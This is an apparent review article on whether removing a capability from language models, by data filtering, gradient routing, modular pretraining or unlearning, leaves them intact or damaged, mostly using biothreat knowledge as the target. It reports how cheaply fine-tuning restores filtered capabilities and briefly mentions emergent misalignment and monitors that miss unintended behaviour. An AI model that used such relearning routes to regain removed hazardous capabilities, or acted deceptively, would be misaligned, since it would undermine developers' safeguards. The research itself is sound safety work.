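# Does training a model without a capability produce a coherent model or a damaged one? The side effects of targeted training

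## What it means to train a model without a capability, and what would count as damage

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers sometimes want a model to lack a particular capability, meaning something it can do when prompted or trained to show it. The motive is often safety, since a model that cannot explain how to make a virus spread more easily is less useful to someone who wants a weapon. Other motives include privacy law and copyright disputes. In each case the developers want the rest of the model to stay as it was, but researchers disagree about whether it does or whether the damage extends well beyond the missing capability. The answer depends on how models acquire capabilities and on what the altered model is compared with.

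### How a language model is made

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights (or parameters), often billions of them, which stay fixed once training ends. When the model processes a text, it computes a second set of numbers, called activations, which depend on both the weights and the text. Researchers call the pattern of activations associated with a subject the model's representation of it.

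A model's weights start out random. In pretraining, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, developers run very large collections of text through the network. At each token, a training algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that makes the correct next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions well. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a judge rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more probable.

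Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, before any fine-tuning. The later stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using each twice. A capability can therefore enter a model at several points, and a developer who wants to keep it out has to watch all of them.

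### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the basic measure of how well a model predicts a text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

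Suppose that a developer alters the model and the third probability drops to 0.01, while the first two stay the same. The average loss rises to 2.23 and the perplexity to 9.3. Those averages look like a general decline, though two of the three predictions have not changed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Beyond Data Filtering* after removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They plotted the loss on each token and found a moderate rise across many biology tokens rather than extreme values on a few.

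Each further drop in loss also takes more data and compute as the loss gets lower. Going from 3 to 2 takes much more than going from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute penalty. A 7% penalty on a subject means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss on that subject with 7% less compute than its full training run used.

### What a developer may want to remove

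The target can be a fact, a skill or a disposition. A fact is a single piece of knowledge, such as which city is the capital of France. A skill is something a model can do across many new cases, such as solving equations or finding flaws in software. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. The difference between a skill and a disposition matters here because a model that always declines to write a computer virus may still be able to write one.

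Even with facts, it is hard to say exactly what a model should no longer know. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, ask whether a model that should no longer state that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Skills are even harder to define this way, since they rarely come from one identifiable set of documents. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of edge detection in images, which may arise from so many different training examples that no natural subset represents it. They exclude such abilities from their definitions.

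Developers have six main routes to a model without a given capability:

- They can filter the training data, removing documents about the subject before or during pretraining.
- They can skip the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning tasks that would teach a skill.
- They can confine the capability to certain parameters during training and switch those off afterwards, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology and as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does with add-on modules.
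- They can unlearn it, which means training the finished model further in order to take the knowledge out.
- They can edit the weights directly so that the model states one fact differently.
- They can train the model not to show the capability, for instance by teaching it to refuse.

All of these count as targeted training in a broad sense: the developer means to change one thing and leave the rest alone.

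### The reference model

Yoon and colleagues argue that damage should be measured by comparing the altered model with one trained by the same procedure without the data whose influence should be removed, rather than with the original model. That data is the forget set F, and the rest of the training set D is the retain set. A model trained on the retain set alone is the reference model. Because training involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of examples, the same procedure can produce a range of reference models. The formal definition therefore requires the distribution of unlearned models to match the distribution of retrained ones, exactly or within a stated tolerance.

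Suppose that F helped the model acquire a further ability that training on the retain set alone would not have produced. The reference model lacks that ability, so an unlearned model that still has it is still influenced by F. Faithful unlearning must therefore remove the further ability too. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later remove its influence. Making the model fail on the problems in that data would not be enough if it kept the general mathematical skill it gained from them.

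The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but the argument depends on the definition. A developer may well reply that nobody wants the reference model, only a safe model that keeps every useful ability. Yoon and colleagues consider that aim legitimate but want it called something else, such as suppression or editing. Another objection is that retraining a frontier model without F costs too much, to which they reply that researchers should name the best substitute they have. A third is that a retrained model may state falsehoods confidently where it lacks evidence, which they consider an expected result of the missing evidence.

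By this argument, a lost ability counts as collateral damage if it lies outside the target and the reference model would still have it. Losses that the reference model shares are a consequence of lacking the target capability. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, apply the same rule to the target itself. They stop unlearning biology soon after the model's loss on biology exceeds that of a model trained on filtered data, because they regard any further rise as degradation.

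One complication is which model to use as the reference. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of the listed examples, from unlearning, which removes the whole concept those examples represent. Suppose the forget set holds two pictures of circles and the training data contain many more. A model retrained without those two still recognises circles, so untraining changes almost nothing. If the listed examples shaped predictions elsewhere, untraining should make those predictions worse. The reference for unlearning the concept is a model that never saw a circle, but it may be impossible in practice to list every circle in the data.

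Training in stages is the other complication. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% with the order. They conclude that a method which uses only the forget set and ignores the model's history cannot, in general, match the reference model. This limit on such methods seems to me beyond dispute, but the reference model can still serve as a yardstick wherever somebody has trained one.

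### An example from biology

Papers on virology describe dangerous viruses and also explain how cells copy genetic material, which school biology courses cover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on hazardous biology and built their tests around this overlap. One set of questions covers knowledge related to biological weapons. Another covers high-school and college biology, which they want the model to keep, and a third covers 53 subjects outside biology.

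Some invented scores illustrate the rule. Suppose a model trained on everything gets 80% on school biology, a model trained without the virology papers gets 76%, and a model that learned the papers and then went through unlearning gets 70%. Of the ten points the unlearned model lost, four come from not having the papers and six are damage. Comparing it only with the original would count all ten as damage, and requiring it to score 80% would mean expecting it to keep the benefit of papers it should perform as if it had never seen.

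Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and treated the articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget set.

| Method | Compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Compute penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 7% | −10% (a gain) |
| Filter out biology and the three related subjects | 67% | −15% (a gain) |
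| Confine biology to removable parameters, then switch them off | 38% | 5% |

If the forget set is the biology articles, the model in the first row is the reference model, and its 7% is a drawback of filtering out those articles. The filtered runs improved on general subjects because they had the same number of training steps, so other articles replaced the biology ones. A reference model therefore depends on what the developer trains on in place of the forget set.

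The gap between 38% and 7% may overstate the damage, because articles on medicine also contain biology, which the simple filter left in. If the target is all biology, including these passages, the right comparison is a model trained without them. Shilov and colleagues expect that perfect filtering would carry a penalty above 7% on the related subjects, though presumably below the 67% that results from discarding whole articles. Some of the 38% is therefore a consequence of removing the biology and some may be damage, but these figures can't separate the two.

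### Three senses of damage

People who call a model damaged may mean that it performs worse outside the targeted capability, that its internal representations are disordered, or that its behaviour is incoherent. A model can have one of these problems without the others.

Filtering out too much data is enough to lower a model's performance. If the target was only biology, the model in the second row of the table lacks a great deal of medicine and chemistry that it should have learned. Yet it was trained entirely by ordinary next-token prediction, with no step intended to disrupt what it had learned.

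Training can also disorder a model without lowering its performance much, and some methods aim for this. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set texts towards random directions while holding its activations on other texts steady. Wybitul and colleagues found that RMU reduced performance on retained subjects by about a hundredth as much as another method, which drives the weights away from their original values. O'Brien and colleagues report a similar result for circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its activations on harmful texts point at right angles to the original ones. General scores fell only slightly, about as little as with filtering.

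Such a model can still be incoherent on the target, where a coherent answer is one that is fluent, relevant and free of self-contradiction. *CRISP* (2025) shows how a Llama model continued a sentence about viruses needing host cells. The original model explained how a virus takes over the cell's machinery, but the version trained with RMU produced a string of "is", "being" and "in". A model that had never read about viruses would more likely write a fluent sentence, perhaps a false one, so this breakdown counts as damage even though it occurs on the target. Harmless subjects can be affected too. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), one unlearned model answered a question about edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here".

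Coherence can also mean that a model's behaviour is consistent across situations. A model may write faultless sentences and keep its test scores while its behaviour changes in areas the training didn't target. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour.

### Where the views part

There are four competing views of what such training produces. The first is that a model that never learned a capability is otherwise intact, because everything else in it developed as usual. The second is that related subjects share so much structure inside the network that removing one harms the others. The third is that later training mostly hides a capability rather than removing it; O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.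 The fourth is that the main side effect of narrow training is a change in the model's character. Several of these views can be true at once of different methods, as many researchers' findings suggest.

The disagreements come down to four questions:

1. Does a good benchmark score show that a model is undamaged, or can harm sit where the usual tests do not look?
2. Is some loss of general ability an unavoidable price of targeted training, or a fault of particular methods?
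3. How does a model behave where the capability is missing: does it admit ignorance, guess fluently, or break down?
4. Does general ability bring an omitted capability back, through inference from what the model did learn or through documents that a user supplies?

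## The view that a model which never learned a capability is whole: filtering the training data

Supporters of data filtering think a language model trained without text on a subject simply lacks that knowledge and isn't suppressing it. They see the model as similar to a person who never studied virology. That person can't answer exam questions on viruses, but nobody would call them damaged, because they aren't holding anything back and the rest of their education is intact.

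O'Brien and colleagues contrast filtering with the usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse. Those safeguards suppress knowledge the model already has, and users keep finding ways around them. Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, made the strongest form of the claim when the University of Oxford announced the results, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

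How training works gives this view some support. A model's weights change only in response to its training text, so a model trained without virology papers isn't pushed to learn virology. Filtering also doesn't have to work against what the model has already learned, as unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues add that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents and keep nearly all the others. They do not extend this argument to dispositions. In the studies they cite, models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models also trained on the toxic text.

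The view is also partly true by definition, since a filter that removes exactly the forget set produces the reference model. Experiments can still test how much other text a real filter removes along with the target, and whether losing that text harms the model.

### Removing whole documents

The target in *Deep Ignorance* is knowledge close to biological weapons. As a stand-in, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on related but fairly harmless topics, such as laboratory techniques for working with viruses. Their filter works in three steps:

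1. A large language model reads about 15,000 scientific papers on these topics and lists technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. After a second check, and after dropping terms that are also common in general biology papers, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A program searches every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the training data.
3. The remaining documents are either discarded outright or passed to a classifier, a small model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which puts back those it judges harmless.

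O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and question answering, a phase known as annealing. The word list alone removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from the second phase to 4.96%. Other text replaced what the filter removed, so all the models were trained on the same number of tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

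The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25% on both biothreat tests. In the second test, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, without showing it the options together, and count the most probable answer as its choice.

| Filter | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy, options hidden | MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | PIQA (physical common sense) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
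|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list in both phases | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in annealing | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list and classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models score about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lose roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. To test whether they did worse only because the filter had removed exam-style text, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained around two points and the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacks the knowledge itself.

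Filtering raises some general scores and lowers others. The harshest filter lowers MMLU by 1.7 points, while the filter that adds the classifier in annealing lowers it by 0.1. The gains on LAMBADA are larger, but a difference of a few points on this test may be noise, since O'Brien and colleagues report 47.1% for the unfiltered baseline in one place and 51.9% in another.

These scores held up even though the word list is crude. In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The share was probably lower in the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier discard only documents it rated more likely than not to be on target, the filter removed 0.94% of the web text instead of 8.42%. If the classifier was right, the word list had removed about eight harmless documents for every harmful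 one. The general scores barely changed despite this loss, which is good evidence for the view because it means a model can do without a fair amount of unrelated text as long as other text replaces it.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a small classifier and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8.

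Performance on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly at that threshold, though mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology, as would be expected if the filter had begun to remove neighbouring subjects. The experiment supports the view only modestly, because the unfiltered model had little of the target knowledge to begin with and the filtered model kept two thirds of it.

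### Removing single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens, because removing a whole document can also remove a lot of unrelated text. One document in a dataset they assembled is about hydroponic farming and how little water it uses, and it mentions food poisoning in passing. A document filter must either discard the text about farming or keep the mention of food poisoning.

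They chose medicine as the capability to remove and biology as the nearby subject to keep. They used medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to have a dangerous capability. They based their definition of medicine on the content of medical exams, so it includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health or non-medical genetics.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. About 600 of the features were medical. A token counts as medical if at least two of these respond to it unusually strongly. The label also spreads to neighbouring tokens that trigger any medical feature, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" is labelled as a whole. Running this procedure on a full training set would take too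 much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it.

They then compared two ways of using the labels. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The nurse gave him ibuprofen, and he went back to work", and the classifier flags "ibuprofen".

- **Loss masking** leaves the sentence as it is but drops the flagged token from the loss. The model is never trained to predict "ibuprofen", though it still reads the word and can use it to predict what follows.
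- **Removal** also replaces the flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the word at all.

With masking, the model may still learn something about ibuprofen from the words that tend to follow it, while removal forces it to learn from sentences with missing words.

Token filtering preserves more of a model's knowledge of biology than document filtering does, because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of documents in the training data contain no tokens that the token classifier labels as medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Discarding them removes as much harmless text as medical text, and still leaves medical passages in the rest. To compare the two methods, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness,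 which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model did equally badly on medical papers, the token-filtered model did better on biology papers.

Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exams. After either kind of filtering, the models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or subjects outside science, although they mention a slight reduction in biology from token filtering. The two kinds of filtering gave about equal results on the retained subjects, but the token-filtered models had less medical knowledge. With removal, the largest model's loss on medical text matched what an ordinary model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute,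 and this gap widened with model size.

That slight loss in biology is not necessarily damage, because human physiology and virology were classed as medical and a biology exam tests both.

Rathi and Radford also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe on a filtered model could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one on an unfiltered model, but it did much worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Similarly, someone with no medical training can see that a page is medical but would struggle to say which specialist wrote it.

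### Filtering a protein model

Labels are a weak point in all of these experiments because no sharp line separates medicine from biology, or harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry. Proteins are easier to sort because public databases record which organism each one comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, used these records in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

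A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in these strings. Researchers use it to predict, among other things, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers already leave viral sequences out of the training data for biological models because a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus.

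Maiwald and colleagues defined a series of nested filters for viral proteins. The widest removes all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Narrower ones remove only the proteins of viruses, of viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), or of viruses that infect humans. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering, for the same number of steps. At the largest size, they tried only the two widest filters.

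Filtering mainly affected the models' performance on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, it changed the loss by at most 0.008 at any model size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change within a margin of 0.02. Maiwald and colleagues also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means none. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose with model size by 0.231 for filtered models and 0.232 for unfiltered ones. Filtering also made the largest model slightly better at predicting which distant parts of a non-viral protein touch.

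This is the clearest support for the view so far, because it tightly limits how large the loss outside the target could be, rather than just failing to find one. But an average over 3,000 proteins could still hide a loss among the few that resemble viral proteins.

Filtering affected some viral families more than others. When all viral proteins were left out of the largest model's training data, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss. Unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best, so those predictions had more room to get worse. For the family that includes influenza, mutation predictions dropped by only 0.018 over nine experiments, so filtering would have given a developer worried about influenza almost no benefit on that task.

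Maiwald and colleagues also recovered the lost performance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the excluded viral sequences, which cost at most about 80 dollars in computing. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the data and a modest budget. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars, given a suitable dataset. Casper's phrase about further training attempts is therefore too strong.

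A model that is whole apart from a gap ought to be able to learn what it missed, just as a person who never studied virology can take a course in it, so none of this shows that the models had a hidden capability. Stronger evidence against the view would be the capability returning after training on something unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' biothreat scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores are what we would expect if they had no capability to recover.

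In the 650-million-parameter protein model, relearning to recover performance on viral proteins raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This increase was small, but larger than any that filtering had caused.

Some evidence points the other way. Scale, which supplies AI training data, reports with Princeton University, the University of Maryland and other partners that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models trained on filtered data. "Persist" may be the wrong word if the model never saw the removed sequences, since it could have inferred something about them from related ones. Either way, the model may still be able to work out some of what was filtered from its training data.

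### Where the evidence is thin

None of these experiments measures the capability that worries developers, which is helping someone build a weapon. That may take planning, laboratory skill and the use of tools as well as the ability to answer questions about viruses. Even as a test of knowledge, WMDP-Bio has flaws. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answer options, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions from their multiple-choice test, but models can probably still guess some of the remaining answers. When they trained filtered models on biology documents that another model had deliberately filled with errors, the scores often went up. The models can hardly have learned correct facts from those documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they had picked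 up enough of a general sense of the subject to guess better.

Another weakness is the lack of labelled data for testing the classifiers. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on examples written by a language model. A large model given written instructions did best on these examples. But when they used it to recheck the documents the small classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

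Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduces the model's performance on everything else.

A deeper problem with labels is that a classifier finds text about a subject, which may not be the text a model learns it from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from training data meant to be in English, because some documents quoted a French phrase or two. They call filtering "a blunt instrument" because a skill might come from text that no classifier would flag.

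The models are also small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and they say it does not match other open models of its size. Rathi and Radford's largest model is about a quarter as big. A weak model has little dangerous capability to lose, and perhaps little of the advanced ability that might depend on the filtered text. Results at this size can't rule out that a much stronger model would be worse at designing vaccines if virology were removed from its training data.

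The tests of what the models kept may also be too coarse to show a loss of knowledge close to the filter's target. O'Brien and colleagues class four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biological. If all the subjects counted equally, a ten-point drop in those four would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points, well within the differences between their filtered models. They therefore score biology separately, but only at high-school and college level. They leave virology and medical genetics, the two subjects most likely to suffer from the filter, out of both measures of what the model should keep. They exclude them from the biology test because the questions overlap too much with the target, and from the test of non-biological subjects because they are biology.

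## The same view within one training run: confining a capability to parts that can be removed

With filtering, a developer has to decide before training what a model will know. If a laboratory needs a model that knows virology and the public should get one that doesn't, the developer has to pretrain two models. Filtering also depends on how accurately the data is labeled.

Gradient routing is an attempt to solve both problems in a single training run. The model trains on everything, but what it learns from the virology papers goes into a small group of parameters that the developer can switch off later. If this works, the rest of the model should be about as intact as a model trained without those papers.

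### Which text changes which weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. For each weight, an ordinary training algorithm calculates the gradient g, which is how steeply the loss on a text rises as the weight increases. In the simplest case, it then changes the weight by −ηg, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. Gradient routing changes the weight by −ηαg instead, where α is a multiplier that the developer chooses according to the text and the part of the network. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 for a particular text and weight stops that text from changing that weight.

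Suppose a weight in the shared part of the network and a weight in a removable part both have a gradient of 2 on a virology paper, and the learning rate η is 0.01. Ordinary training lowers both weights by 0.02. If α is 0 for the shared part, only the removable weight changes. The model still uses both parts to predict the text, so the restriction applies only to learning.

Switching parameters off, usually by setting them to zero, is called ablation. If no virology paper changed the shared part, that part learned only from the other texts, which are the ones a filtered model would have trained on. Ablating the removable part can therefore approximate never having trained on the virology papers. The match isn't exact, because the shared part learned alongside the removable part and may depend on it.

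That dependence can be severe. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the model, raising its loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Fine-tuning on web pages for 32 steps reversed most of the increase in general loss. After retraining on two of the biology texts, the model's loss on that subject was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on web pages.

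### A core with removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues build the removable parts into the model from the start. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a standard language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that transforms the activations for each token separately. GRAM keeps one large MLP, the core, and adds a small one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the results of whichever blocks are switched on:

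output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

Here h is the activations entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to Eₙ are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module, a virologist's version computes E₁(h) + E₂(h) and the public version computes only E₁(h). One training run with four auxiliary modules gives 16 possible versions.

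What the model learns from a batch of text depends on the subject and on two probabilities:

- On general text, the core runs and learns. With a probability called core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
- On text about a restricted subject, the core and the matching module both run, and the module always learns. The core and the other shared parameters learn only with a probability called auxiliary spread.

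### The compute ratio and the trade-offs

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, which is in effect 1 minus the compute penalty used earlier. They find the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, had the same loss on a subject as the altered model. They then divide that step number by the number of the step matching the ordinary model's final loss. A ratio above 1 means the altered model does better than the ordinary one.

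To find the matching step, they fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss during training, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−β, where s is the step and A, s₀ and β are fitted constants. Suppose that s₀ is 0, β is 0.1, and the ordinary model finishes at step 10,000 with a loss of 2.5 on virology. If the altered model has a loss of 2.6, its compute ratio is (2.5/2.6)^(1/0.1), or about 0.68. The ordinary model reached that loss at about step 6,760, so a 4% higher loss corresponds to a compute penalty of about 32%.

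Roland and colleagues used this measure to test both probabilities on Simple Stories, a collection of about two million children's stories that a language model wrote on 48 topics. The table shows the two extremes of auxiliary spread, with core robustness fixed at 0.5.

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Restricted topic, module on | Restricted topics, modules off | Modules off, after fine-tuning on those topics |
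|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core never learns from restricted topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 (core always learns from them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Strict isolation removes more of the capability, but it also weakens everything the developer wants to keep, because stories about aliens contain plenty of ordinary English that the core then can't learn from. With no isolation, the core learns the restricted topics itself, so switching off a module removes much less.

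Core robustness controls how much the core and modules depend on each other. At 0, the core scores 0.98 on general stories when it runs alone but 0.87 with a module on, because no module was trained on general text. At 1, the core never runs alone during training, and its score without modules falls to 0.79. The same kind of dependence damaged the virology model of Cloud and colleagues. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scores about 0.93 with or without a module. Much of the damage from ablation can therefore be avoided by sometimes training the model without the part that will be removed.

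### How close GRAM comes to filtering

For the main comparison on Simple Stories, Roland and colleagues gave modules to four topics: alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They compared one GRAM model of about 26 million parameters with five filtered models. They trained one filtered model on only the other 44 topics, and each of the remaining filtered models on those 44 plus one of the four topics with modules.

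| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Every difference between the two methods is smaller than the margin of error on GRAM's score. On removed topics, GRAM has a ratio of 0.77, and the filtered models, which serve as the reference, have 0.78. Both ratios are high because most of what helps to predict a children's story is common to all topics, so 0.77 does not indicate poor removal.

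The stories also look more like the work of a model missing one capability than of a damaged model. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the ordinary model writes about a spaceship. GRAM with the alien module off writes about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model writes about a little robot that jumps out of a broom. Roland and colleagues print continuations for only two openings, so these are illustrations rather than a test of coherence.

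They then trained 800-million-parameter models on more realistic data. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. They processed the general scientific papers in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a difference in score would reflect the subject rather than the layout.

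GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, the subject left on and the subjects switched off, using a fifth of the compute needed to train the five filtered models. Its results also closely tracked those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method, but it restored less of the subjects that GRAM had removed.

In the 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues also multiplied one module's output by a number they raised gradually from 0 to 1. Performance on that module's subject rose steadily to about the ordinary model's level, while the score on general text stayed at about 1. If ablation disrupted machinery that the model also uses for general text, the general score should have changed too. Its stability is good evidence that the core is intact, at least on average over a large body of text.

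A simpler method did about as well in this comparison. It trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each restricted subject. Adapters can therefore also keep a subject separate, as gradient routing does, when every document has a label. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because its performance held steady while the model with adapters generally got worse.

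### Absorption of unlabelled text

Gradient routing has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing only the token "California" to a single position in its activations. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which nobody had routed there. They call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

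1. Labelled examples create features in the removable part that are also useful for related text.
2. When the model reads related text without a label, those features help to predict it, which lowers the loss.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The second step requires the removable part to run on unlabelled text. An older design called DEMix runs only one subject's block at a time, so its restricted block never runs on unlabelled text. DEMix showed no absorption, as expected if this explanation is correct.

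Roland and colleagues tested absorption in 400-million-parameter models by hiding the labels of half the training data. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM ran the core and all the modules on that half and updated them all. With every module off, GRAM removed much more of the restricted capability, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. It did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 to filtering's 0.99.

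Hiding labels at random is a fairly easy test, because the labelled half resembles the unlabelled half. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as hazardous papers in unusual wording. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a situation closer to this, where the monitors that label a model's behaviour systematically miss some cases. Its experiments route learning into adapters on frozen pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, so they concern what a model learns after pretraining.

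### Stricter isolation in SGTM

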